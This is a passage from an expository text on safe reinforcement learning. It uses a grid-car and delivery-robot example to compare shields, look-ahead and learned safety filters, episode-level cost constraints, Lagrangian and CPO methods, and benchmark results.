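Control engineers describe the same idea with sets. A set of states is *controlled-invariant* if some policy, started anywhere in the set, never leaves it. The states in which the car is parked form such a set, and so do the states with a speed of at most 1. Merging two controlled-invariant sets gives another, because the controller can use whichever policy suits its current state. There is therefore a largest controlled-invariant set without failures, and it contains exactly the viable states.

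In 2025 Oh and colleagues proved that, from any state outside this largest set, no policy that acts on the current state alone can guarantee safety for all time. If some policy could, the set of all states from which it is certain to stay safe would be controlled-invariant, because the system would remain in that set whatever happened next. Adding this set to the largest one would then produce a larger controlled-invariant set, which is a contradiction.

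The result shows only that safety cannot be guaranteed from a state outside the largest set. If a gust of wind might push the car into the wall, a state can lie outside the set even though the car would survive from it 999 times in 1,000. The grid car's movements are deterministic, so a crash is certain from any state outside the set.

The largest set is also why a perfect filter need not reduce long-run reward, as the previous section explained. Oh and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same for an agent behind the filter as for one that knew the safe actions from the start, because both values satisfy the same equation and that equation has only one solution.

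A filter that protects a smaller set loses this property. Suppose the car starts from a standstill with 10 free cells and earns reward for reaching the wall quickly without hitting it. A filter that limits the speed to 1 is safe, but the trip takes ten steps. Under the stopping-distance rule, the car can travel at speeds 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 1 and arrive in six steps.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, names these two qualities for shields, the filters that engineers derive from a formal rule. A shield is *correct* if no run of the shielded agent can break the rule. A correct shield is *minimally correct* if it overrides an agent only when every other correct shield would too. The stopping-distance rule is minimally correct, the speed limit of 1 is correct but not minimally correct, and the one-step check is not correct. Cano Córdoba proves that a minimally correct shield never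 interferes with an agent that already follows the rule.

Some rules, such as "recharge at least once", have no minimally correct shield. A correct shield must force a recharge at some point, but whichever point the designer chooses, an agent might have been about to recharge one step later without being forced. "Never hit the wall" is easier because there is a last moment at which the car can still brake, and a shield can wait until then to intervene.

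### Searching ahead in Atari games

Most systems have no stopping-distance formula. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) studied what a search can do without one, using Atari games run in an emulator that a program can rewind and replay. They wrote 43 safety properties for the games, such as "don't let the gun overheat" and "don't lose a life", and checked seven trained agents against them from 30 starting positions per game.

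Every agent broke the same 24 of the 43 properties, and only four properties held for all agents. Agents with higher scores were usually safer (the correlation was 0.69), but none satisfied even half of the properties. Some failures were surprisingly basic. In the game *Assault*, every agent overheated its gun, even though the screen shows a heat bar and not firing always prevents overheating. These were the leading game-playing agents of their day, trained only for score, so we can infer little from these results about agents in 2026. The repair is the more lasting part of the work.

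Giacobbe and Kroening call a property *shallow* if, whenever an agent violates it, the agent could still have avoided the violation at most ten frames earlier. Avoiding overheating is a shallow property, but hitting at least one pin in *Bowling* isn't, because the ball rolls for hundreds of frames after the throw that caused the miss.

Before each action, their shield simulates the game in the emulator and picks the action the agent ranks highest among those that begin a safe path of the chosen length. Looking 3 steps ahead was enough to make the agents satisfy every shallow property they had violated. Looking 5 steps ahead also made them satisfy some harder properties that they had nearly satisfied without the shield. But of the 43 properties, 26 still failed in every run for one of the two agents tested with a look-ahead of 5, and 21 for the other, with or without the shield.

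A much longer search is infeasible. If the agent has $n$ actions at each step, there are up to $n^H$ sequences of length $H$. An Atari player has 18 actions, so there are 5,832 sequences of three steps, 1,889,568 of five and about 3.6 trillion of ten. The shield avoids most of this work by first trying what the agent would have done, and searching only if that turns out badly. But the worst case is still exponential, and *Bowling* would need a horizon of hundreds of frames.

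When the search finds no safe path, the shield returns control to the original policy. Giacobbe and Kroening call a policy bounded-safe if it starts a safe path of length $H$ whenever one exists. If none exists, any action satisfies this definition, so the formal guarantee doesn't restrict what the policy does in that case.

With a horizon of three, this shield lets the grid car accelerate from speed 3 to 4 when 9 cells are free. One step later it finds no safe path and hands control to the policy. If the policy holds speed 4 for another step, the car hits the wall at speed 3 or more, whereas full braking would have cut the impact speed to 1. The whole drive, including the crash, is bounded-safe. An auditor who sees a certificate of bounded safety should therefore ask how the designer chose the horizon and what the system does when the search fails.

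One way to avoid exponential growth in computation is to fix the escape manoeuvre in advance, as the simulation-based filter of Oh and colleagues does. The filter tries only one fallback policy after each proposed action, so its computation grows in proportion to the horizon, and it can look 100 steps ahead. But it may reject an action from which another manoeuvre would have saved the car. This problem doesn't arise for the grid car, because full braking is always the best escape.

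### Looking ahead with a learned model

An emulator is a perfect copy of the game. A robot on a pavement has no such copy of its surroundings, so later methods learn a model from experience and use it to look ahead.

The shield in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a *world model*, a neural network that learns to predict how the game will continue. Before each action, the shield samples 512 imagined futures, each of which begins with the proposed action and continues for 15 steps under the agent's normal policy. Small errors in the model accumulate and make longer simulations unreliable, so from step 15 onwards the shield relies on a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the cost still to come. This extends the horizon to 30 steps. If at least 99 percent of the futures are safe, the agent takes the action. Otherwise,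 a backup policy trained only to avoid violations chooses another.

Unlike the emulator's shield, which looked for any safe path, this test checks the path the agent is likely to take. If a car's policy never brakes, the test would intervene with 20 free cells ahead, even though the car needs only 10 to stop. It also doesn't check that the backup policy can prevent a crash.

The guarantee has become a statistical one. Goodall and Belardinelli want the chance of a violation within the horizon to be at most 10 percent, and their 99 percent threshold adds an allowance of $\epsilon = 0.09$ for estimation error. If the model were perfect, then to be within $\epsilon$ of the true probability with confidence $1-\delta$, the shield would need

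$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

futures. With $m = 512$, this gives a confidence of about 99.95 percent. For a learned model the required number is four times as large, so the same 512 futures support a confidence of only about 75 percent. Even this holds only if, in every state, the model's probabilities for the next state are within $\epsilon/30 = 0.003$ of the true ones. They admit that this assumption is "quite strong".

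In five Atari games, the agent broke the rules less often during training with a shield than without one, but the size of the improvement varied widely. In a martial arts game, violations fell from 427,476 to 10,936. In a driving game, they fell only from 167,933 to 132,147, and two older agents without shields had fewer violations than that. Each agent was trained only once per game because computing power was limited, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The shield also learns from scratch and offers few guarantees early in training.

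A model tends to be least accurate where it has the least training data. To account for this, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train several networks to predict the next state and count a situation as unsafe when the networks disagree by more than a threshold, even if nothing bad would happen there. They then use the model to train a filter that avoids both failures and uncertain regions. The agent explores the real environment with this filter in place, and the new data improves the model, so the next filter can be less strict.

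Eisele and colleagues use a weaker definition of viability than the one for the grid car. They call a state viable if some policy stays safe for $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. They explain that they can't extend this to all time because the random disturbances in their setting have no upper limit. Given enough time, a disturbance large enough to make the system unsafe will occur.

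The researchers tested the method on a cart that must balance a pole while moving to a goal, and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables. Over ten runs of each, it caused at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than the three methods they compared it with. On the cart, there was at most one failure per run. On both tasks, it earned at least as much reward as the other two safe methods, but less than a learner with no safety mechanism. On the walker, performance stopped improving early, and they suspect that the method is slow to extend the well-understood region when there are many dimensions. The method also needs initial data from the real system, and its safety carries over to that system only where the model is accurate.

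Their filter has one feature that could help an auditor. During training it earns 1 point for each safe step and loses $1/(1-\gamma)$ points at a failure, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This makes it possible to convert the estimated score $Q$ of a state into time:

$$\text{expected steps to failure} \;\ge\; \log_\gamma \frac{1-(1-\gamma)\,Q}{2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible score is 100, and a score of 90 means that failure is on average at least 298 steps away. A fleet manager can discuss 298 steps more easily than a score of 90. But the conversion is valid only if the network's estimate is accurate, and even when the average is 298 steps, failure can still happen on the fifth step.

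### Safety critics instead of search

A critic can also replace the search altogether. An ideal version of the harm critic that Zhang and colleagues trained for their humanoid robot satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = \max\Big(h(s),\; \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big),$$

where $h(s)$ is the harm in the current state and $s'$ is the state that follows. In words, the worst harm from here on is either the harm now or the worst harm still to come, whichever is greater. Training applies this equation again and again to recorded steps, and so passes information about a crash backwards to the decisions that led to it.

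The grid car shows what such a critic has to learn. Let the harm be the number of cells by which the car overruns the wall, counted as negative while there is still room. The ideal critic for a new speed $v$ at distance $d$ is then

$$Q = \frac{v(v+1)}{2} - d,$$

and accepting only actions with $Q \le 0$ is the same as applying the stopping-distance rule. For the car, anyone can write the answer down. For a humanoid with 29 joints nobody can, and a neural network has to approximate it.

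Training usually requires a discount, which changes the answer. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, the learning target is

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\big(h(s),\, Q(s',a')\big).$$

The ideal critic gives +1 for the fatal acceleration to speed 4 with 9 free cells. With $\gamma = 0.99$, working backwards from the crash gives about +0.80, and the filter still rejects the action. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the result is about −0.86, so the filter accepts the action and the car crashes, even though the critic has solved its equation exactly. The discount therefore affects safety, although it looks like a technical detail of training. Zhang and colleagues name discounting and learning errors as reasons why their critic provides an estimate and not a certificate.

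One test of the method uses a problem with a known exact solution. A point moves along a line with limited acceleration and braking, and must stay within one unit of the centre, while the reward encourages it to move outwards. Of 4,096 random starts, 350 were impossible to keep safe. From all the others, the learned filter kept the point safe in every run, and its reward was almost as high as the exact solution's (−220.6 against −219.4). The filter had learned to brake close to the true boundary.

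This result depended on the training data. Part of the data came from runs in which a backup policy, trained to keep harm low, took control. When the researchers replaced these runs with ordinary ones, the safety rate fell to an average of 84 percent and varied widely between training runs. They suggest this likely happened because the critic then had to judge actions unlike any it had seen. A critic's errors can thus come from gaps in the training data that can't be found by examining the critic alone.

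Oh and colleagues also had to decide how high a safety estimate must be before their learned filter, which allowed some violations in tests, would accept an action. They used a trained network because exact methods for computing the largest safe set work only for systems with up to about six continuous dimensions, and observations from their simulated car contained 40 or 72 numbers, depending on the task. They tried a range of thresholds and kept those that best combined high reward with few violations, which were 0.4 for one task and 0.1 for the other. An auditor can read a threshold chosen this way but can't check it against any physical requirement.

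Critics have one clear advantage over the Atari shield because they still give guidance when no safe action exists. In theory, an ideal version of Zhang and colleagues' filter would then choose an action whose predicted harm is at most $D^2/\lambda$ above the lowest achievable, where $D$ is the greatest distance between any two actions and $\lambda$ is the filter's penalty weight. When the point on the line started where no action was safe, it braked at once, and the average harm matched that of the exact solution. When a push made the humanoid fall towards a protected area and none of the tested controllers could keep it out, it intruded about 40 percent less deeply on average with the filter than without one. On the grid, such a filter would make the car that can't avoid the wall brake and hit it at speed 1.

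### Learned feasible sets

Related methods use learning to estimate the boundary of the safe region. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, distinguish the *safe set*, the states that break no limit now, from the *feasible set*, the states from which the current policy will never break one. Their feasible set depends on the policy, so it can be much smaller than the set of viable states. If a car's policy never brakes, no state in which the car is moving is feasible, even with 1,000 free cells ahead.

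One method learns a risk function that is zero on the feasible set and positive everywhere else. In its simplest form, the function is $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash 10 steps away has a risk of 0.90, and a crash 1,000 steps away has a risk of 0.00004. A network can't reproduce zero exactly, so in practice a state counts as feasible if its estimated risk is below some small threshold. A state that leads to a sufficiently distant crash will therefore be misclassified as feasible.

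The method uses this function only during training. At each update, it calculates one direction of change that would raise the reward and another that would lower the risk. If they conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other and combines what remains. Hao and colleagues prove that a small enough step in the combined direction raises the reward and lowers the risk if the two directions are known exactly and are not direct opposites. In practice, the method estimates them from samples. After training, no filter screens the policy's actions before they reach the motors, so safety depends entirely on what the policy has learned.

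One of their tests is a more realistic version of the car and the wall, with continuous speed and distance. They compared the learned stopping boundary with the true one, which they calculated by simulating full braking from a dense grid of states. The two agreed over most of the range, with larger errors in regions the agent had rarely visited. The trained policy stopped in time from all 15 test positions, at an average cost 1.05 percent above the optimum. Of four established methods that limit average or total cost, one also stopped every time, but at a cost 39 percent above the optimum, and the other three each crashed from at least one position.

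On four harder navigation tasks, violations occurred in less than 0.5 percent of episodes for a car and a four-legged robot, but in 4.9 percent for a simple point robot and 4.5 percent for a racing car. With the racing car, an earlier method that also learns feasible regions earned nearly twice as much reward but broke the limits in 84 percent of episodes. Hao and colleagues report violation rates and rewards for these four tasks, but no true boundary to compare with the learned one.

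## What do constraints over a whole episode promise?

The viable set matters for limits that must never be broken, but many limits are looser. The robot's owner may tolerate overheating on one trip in a thousand, or heavy wear on some trips as long as the yearly repair bill stays within budget. Such constraints apply to the whole episode. Several of them sound alike but permit very different behaviour.

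### Four limits on the same cost

Let $X = \sum_t c(s_t,a_t)$ be the total cost of one episode, leaving discounting aside. The most common constraint limits its average:

$$\mathbb{E}[X] \le d.$$

Suppose policy A incurs a cost of 1 in every episode, while policy B incurs no cost in 99 percent of episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 1 percent. Both average 1 per episode, so they either both satisfy or both violate any limit on the average cost.

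A limit on the average cost does restrict bad episodes a little. Costs are never negative, so if a policy averages 1, at most one episode in ten can have a cost of 10 or more. A larger share would push the average above 1. By the same arithmetic, an average limit of 25 allows one episode in four to have a cost of 100.

A stricter constraint sets a budget that no episode may exceed:

$$\Pr[X \le d] = 1.$$

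With $d = 10$, this accepts A and rejects B. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) argue for this form in *Sauté RL* with the example of landing a plane, where a success probability of 0.99 may not be good enough. (Their method turns the budget into a check at each step, as described in the next section.) A softer version of the constraint allows a small share of exceptions, for example by letting the cost exceed 10 in at most 0.5 percent of episodes. This also accepts A and rejects B, but it ignores how far the cost goes over the limit.

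The *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, takes the size into account. It is the average over the worst cases only, for example the worst 5 percent of episodes. Sootla and colleagues give a formula that goes back to earlier work on risk:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_\nu \Big( \nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, X-\nu)\big] \Big).$$

For the worst 5 percent of episodes, $\alpha$ is 0.95 and the fraction equals 20. The best $\nu$ is the cost at which the worst cases begin, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. The formula then gives 1 for A and $0 + 20 \times 1 = 20$ for B. Counting also gives 20 for B, since a fifth of the worst 5 percent of B's episodes cost 100 and the rest cost nothing.

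Two more invented policies show that the last two rules can disagree.

| Policy | Cost of an episode | Average | Episodes above 10 | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| B | 100 in 1% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1% | 20 |
| C | 250 in 0.4% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.4% | 20 |
| D | 11 in 2% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 0.22 | 2% | 4.4 |

The 0.5 percent rule accepts C and rejects D. A limit of 10 on CVaR, the average cost of the worst 5 percent of episodes, does the opposite, which seems more sensible if a cost of 250 is much worse than a cost of 11. But a CVaR limit also permits a disaster that is rare enough. A cost of 100,000 in one episode in a million would add only 2 to the average.

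The remaining constraint limits the chance of ever entering an unsafe state:

$$\Pr[\,s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t\,] \le \xi.$$

If each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, policy A enters an unsafe state on every trip and policy B on one trip in a hundred. With $\xi$ at 5 percent, this rule accepts B and rejects A. That is right if the first second of overheating ruins the motor and the next 99 do no further damage. Which policy is safer depends on how harm accumulates, and the owner has to know that before choosing a formula.

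Wachi and colleagues describe this last constraint as hard to solve directly. Most researchers approximate it or add assumptions. One approximation uses the fact that the chance of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the average number of unsafe steps:

$$\Pr[\text{at least one unsafe step}] \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

Keeping the average number below 0.01 thus guarantees a chance below 1 percent. This substitute rule is stricter than the 1 percent limit itself. Policy B meets that limit, but its average of 1 is a hundred times too high for the substitute rule.

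### The linear programme

For a small problem, a computer can find the best policy under an average limit without any trial and error. The method, which Kushwaha and colleagues set out in their survey, is a *linear programme*: it maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. The unknowns are the numbers $x(s,a)$, each the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. With $\rho(s)$ for the chance of starting in $s$ and $P$ for the transition probabilities, the programme is

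$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d,$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s.$$

The last line requires visits to each state to equal starts there plus transitions into it. Dividing each $x(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives the policy's probability of taking action $a$ in that state.

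The two-route robot makes one choice per trip, so its programme has only two unknowns, the share $h$ of hill trips and the share $q$ of river trips. The programme maximises $10h + 7q$ subject to $14h + 8q \le 10$ and $h + q = 1$. The solution is $h = 1/3$, which is the random mixture from the first section.

This method does no learning, so it can't break limits during training. Its guarantee is only as good as the transition probabilities that someone supplies. The number of unknowns it must solve for is also a difficulty. A robot with 1,000 positions, 100 battery levels, 50 motor temperatures and 10 commands already needs 50 million.

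### What the multiplier guarantees

Larger problems need an approach that works from experience. The *Lagrangian* method moves the limit into the objective:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the policy's average total reward and cost. For any fixed $\lambda$, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty. The outer problem looks for the right penalty weight, and the multiplier update from the first section does this by raising $\lambda$ while the limit is broken and lowering it otherwise. Engineers call such methods *primal-dual*, because they adjust the policy and the multiplier side by side.

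With the two routes and a limit of 10, the inner objective is $10 - 4\lambda$ for the hill and $7 + 2\lambda$ for the river. The larger of the two is lowest at $\lambda = 0.5$, where both equal 8. The best constrained policy also earns 8. Kushwaha and colleagues note that this agreement, called strong duality, holds under certain conditions.

However, at $\lambda = 0.5$ the two routes score the same, so taking the hill on a third of trips scores no better than any other mix. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0.45, the step size is 0.05 and the agent always takes the route with the higher score. It first takes the hill, which causes wear of 14 and raises $\lambda$ to 0.65. It then takes the river road twice, and $\lambda$ falls to 0.55 and then 0.45, where the cycle starts again. Wear averages exactly 10 over the cycle, but no single policy in the cycle has a wear of 10, and which one the owner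 ends up with depends on when training stops.

A short calculation shows what the update guarantees in general. Each update raises the multiplier by at least $\alpha(J_c - d)$, so after $K$ updates

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{K+1} - \lambda_1}{\alpha K}.$$

If the multiplier stays bounded, the average excess over all of training shrinks towards zero or below. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) analyses this kind of average for several agents under shared limits, assuming that costs are bounded and that some policy meets every limit with room to spare. The guarantee covers all the policies tried during training as a group, so a cautious period can offset a dangerous one.

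A neural network usually changes its behaviour more gradually than the two-route robot does, but it still swings. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the swings to the multiplier's update rule, which control engineers call integral control. The multiplier is a running total of past excesses, so it is still low when a violation begins and still high after the violation has ended. They added a term proportional to the present excess and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing, so that the penalty can react before the running total catches up. This damped the swings, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognised difficulty, even with a single multiplier.

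### Constrained policy optimisation

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) aim to keep every policy during training close to meeting the cost limit. They point out that when a multiplier is adjusted gradually during training, only the policy at convergence is sure to meet the limit. Their method, CPO, instead computes a new multiplier at each update.

CPO relies on the *advantage* of an action, which is how much more reward or cost it brings in the long run than the current policy's usual choice in that state. Write $A_r$ for the reward advantage and $A_c$ for the cost advantage. From the current policy $\pi_k$, the next one solves

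$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[A_r(s,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[A_c(s,a)]}{1-\gamma} \le d, \qquad D(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The first condition uses data from the old policy to predict the new policy's cost. This prediction has an error because the new policy will visit somewhat different states. The second condition keeps the error small by limiting the divergence $D$ between the two policies' action probabilities. The policies within this limit form the *trust region*.

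Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the cost of the next policy:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the new policy's largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, in any state. The bound is real but loose. With the common settings $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the fraction comes to about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If the new policy's choices in a single state cost 0.02 units more than the old policy's, the theorem permits an excess of 28, which is more than the usual benchmark limit of 25. A version of the update with a strict guarantee exists, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

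The working algorithm approximates further by replacing the objective and the limit with linear estimates. It then shortens the step until samples suggest that the limit holds. If no step in the trust region meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost and ignores reward. In most experiments, Achiam and colleagues also created a safety margin by adding the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon to the cost.

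"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested CPO on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples without touching bombs. The robots were a moving point, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. CPO held the cost close to the limit in all the tasks, and almost exactly at it for the point. The primal-dual method usually met the limit by the end but over- or under-corrected on the way. With that method, the ant on the circle task kept roughly to the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its costs rose faster than the multiplier could. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations for the point but could cut its reward substantially.

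Later benchmarks were less favorable to CPO. *GUARD* (2023) ranked Lagrangian methods first for safety and CPO's family second. CPO-type methods kept their rewards high but became less safe on robots with many joints. CPO's guarantee for each exact update evidently doesn't extend to approximate updates.

### How often do methods keep a limit of 25?

Much of the evidence comes from two related sets of simulated tasks. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, in which robots reach goals or push boxes among hazards. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) extended it, notably with tasks that limit a robot's speed. The usual limit is an average cost of 25 per episode, which in the speed tasks allows an average of 25 steps per episode above the speed limit. That is still far below the average costs of 448 to 960 that *OmniSafe* (2023)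 reports on four of the speed tasks for algorithms that ignore cost.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. They built eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty, and trained each method ten times for 500 million steps in each of the 24 settings. They measured the final policy's average cost over 128 episodes and counted a method as safe in a setting if that average was below 25. The table shows six of their methods and, for reference, PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost.

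| Method | How it handles cost | Settings within the limit (of 24) | Settings with the highest reward among safe methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Trust region, related to CPO | 20 | 6 |
| PPO-PID | Multiplier with the terms of Stooke and colleagues | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty weight that rises during violations | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 |
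| PPO-Sauté | Tracks the remaining budget in the state | 6 | 1 |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 3 | 2 |

The plain multiplier method stayed within the limit in almost every setting, but it earned less reward. The method with the strictest aim, that no episode should exceed the budget, failed to meet even the average limit in 18 of 24 settings. Tomilin and colleagues also changed the limit for PPO-Lagrangian to 15 and to 35, and its cost rose and fell with the limit. Lowering the limit by 10 reduced reward far more than raising it by 10 increased it.

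The final scores don't show whether a method exceeded the budget earlier in training. On a task in which a humanoid must walk without exceeding a speed limit, four methods ended below the budget of 25, but three of them had exceeded it before then. P3O's excess on that task, averaged over all of training, was larger than the budget. PPO-PID's extra terms worked as intended, since it overshot less than PPO-Lagrangian on every easiest-level task where either overshot.

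For three of the methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, cost stayed near the limit under most training settings, but reward rankings were fragile. Changing one general setting more than doubled the reward of three methods on a box-pushing task and moved them ahead of FOCOPS. Even PPO stayed within the limit on two of the easiest tasks, so every method's count includes some easy passes. OmniSafe's *Case Study* ranked one pair of methods the other way, finding that P3O kept to the limit better than PPO-Lagrangian on four tasks after 10 million steps. Most importantly, a count based on averages would pass policy B as readily as policy A.

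### Aiming for zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, so they set the limit at zero. This is a problem for the older methods because the cost can never be below zero, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. If the multiplier starts too low, the agent stays unsafe for a long time, and if it climbs too high, the agent becomes permanently overcautious.

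CPO has a different problem because it spends considerable time on recovery steps. For example, the delivery robot could take a short street with a crossing where it sometimes drives too fast. Avoiding the street may be the quickest way to reduce cost, so a recovery step makes the robot visit it less often, even though the robot could have kept the shortcut and stayed safe by slowing down at the crossing. Wagner and colleagues prove that CPO can get stuck this way in a small example.

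SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region. The SB-TRPO paper sets this fraction at 0.75, and the rest of the permitted change can go towards reward. With a fraction of 1, the method is the same as CPO. For problems with finitely many states and exact updates, the paper proves that any fraction below 1 leads to the lowest achievable cost and, among policies with that cost, to the highest reward.

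SB-TRPO was compared with ten other methods on seven of the harder Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs of 20 million steps each. The reported results include average cost and the share of episodes with no cost. The table shows seven of the eleven methods on one task, in which a simple robot must reach a goal among hazards.

| Method | Episodes with zero cost | Average cost | Average reward |
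|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 88% | 8.7 | −2.5 |
| CPO | 86% | 9.3 | −1.5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 17 | 0.11 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 18 | 2.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 42 | 2.8 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 88 | 6.5 |
| CUP | 15% | 110 | 7.2 |

Each row of the table shows less safety and more reward than the row above it. SB-TRPO got a third of the reward of the least safe method, but 68 percent of its episodes were clean, compared with 15 percent. It was still far from the safest method. CPO had more clean episodes, though its negative reward means it made no useful progress towards the goal. The trade-off was better on easier tasks. When a car had to circle inside a boundary, SB-TRPO and CPO both kept 99 percent of episodes clean, but SB-TRPO's reward was 7.5 and CPO's was 0.96. TRPO-Lagrangian had a reward of 13 on that task, with 81 percent of episodes clean.

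SB-TRPO's average cost on the goal task is 18, below the usual limit of 25, so its policy would count as safe on a standard benchmark. But the policy resembles B much more than A, because 32 percent of its episodes included a violation, and the average cost of those episodes must have been about 56 ($18 / 0.32$).

Wagner and colleagues also raised the limit for four of the older methods to 15. For CPO on a swimming robot with a speed limit, the share of episodes without a violation fell from 99 percent to 0.1 percent, since the robot could now speed a little in nearly every episode. They conclude that on the easier tasks a looser limit makes policies much less safe without much gain in reward. In their results for the circling task, however, CPO's average reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 even when episodes with a violation counted as zero.

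The comparison has some weaknesses. The older methods ran with default settings apart from the limit, while Wagner and colleagues chose the 0.75 after trying several values on these benchmark tasks. The results also rest on five runs, and Tomilin and colleagues found on their own tasks that five runs typically fix a score only to within about 22 percent either way. None of the methods came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, partly because the cost appears only when the robot touches a hazard, so it learns nothing from a near miss. Wagner and colleagues therefore recommend adding safeguards when the policy goes into use. They also assume that training happens where violations do no harm.

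*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the budget with a survival condition based on the cost at each step. Its methods committed substantially fewer violations than an unconstrained learner and kept competitive rewards. But the paper treats the limit of 25 as a test of where its approach stops applying, because surviving each step is a different goal from keeping total cost within a budget.

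### Wear, energy and collisions

An average limit is the right one when a good trip makes up for a bad one. Suppose the owner replaces the drivetrain after 10,000 units of wear. At an average of 10 units per trip, the drivetrain lasts about 1,000 trips, whether every trip causes 10 units or a third cause 14 and the rest 8. The electricity bill works the same way. For costs like these, a stricter rule would forbid the hill route and lose reward for no benefit.

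Wagner and colleagues likewise consider average limits appropriate for wear and resource use. But an average limit isn't enough for one of their examples, a robot that must complete its mission before its battery runs out. A robot that uses 80 percent of its charge on an average trip may still need 110 percent on a windy one, and charge saved on earlier trips can't make up the difference. The battery therefore needs a budget that no trip may exceed, rather than the average limit that suits the bill.

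*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) criticises average limits for spreading the danger of one moment over the whole trajectory. A car must keep its distance from other traffic at all times, because a large average distance cannot offset a single collision. The paper trains an emergency controller to maximise a survival rate $\Lambda$, defined so that the chance of remaining safe for $n$ steps shrinks roughly in proportion to $\Lambda^n$. At a rate of 0.999, the chance of remaining safe for 1,000 steps would be only about 37 percent.

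## Can a constraint over many steps be checked one step at a time?

A battery budget covers a whole trip, but a safety filter checks one action at a time. If no trip may exceed the budget, the filter can check that limit at each step by tracking a single number, the amount of charge left in the budget.

### Carrying the budget along

Let $d$ be the budget, $c_t$ the cost of step $t$, and $b_t$ the amount left just before that step. Then $b_1 = d$ and $b_{t+1} = b_t - c_t$. Wachi and colleagues show that keeping the total within the budget is equivalent to making every single cost fit within what is left:

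$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \le d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c_t \le b_t \ \text{ for every } t \le T.$$

To prove this, first suppose that every cost fits within the remaining budget. Then the last one does too, so $c_T \le b_T$. Since $b_T$ is $d$ minus all the earlier costs, the total is at most $d$. Now suppose that the total is at most $d$. Costs are never negative, so the first $t$ of them also add up to at most $d$. Subtracting the first $t-1$ costs from both sides gives $c_t \le b_t$.

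With a budget of 3 and costs of 1, 0, 2 and 1, the filter refuses the fourth action:

| Step | Left before | Cost | Verdict | Left after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Accept | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Accept | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | Accept | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | Refuse | 0 |

In the lemma printed in the survey by Wachi and colleagues, the sum mistakenly stops at the previous step, but the proof requires it to include the current one. In the example, the three earlier costs add up to exactly 3, so the printed condition holds at step 4 even though the fourth cost takes the total over the limit. A filter that used the printed condition would still allow the robot's last action.

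The proof also depends on costs never being negative. Suppose the robot uses 4 units of charge climbing a hill and regains 2 on the way down. Its net use is 2, within a budget of 3, but the filter would refuse the climb. The refusal is right for a battery, because the robot would run flat before it reached the top. When costs can be positive or negative, the step-by-step check limits the running total at every step, and *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies this rule.

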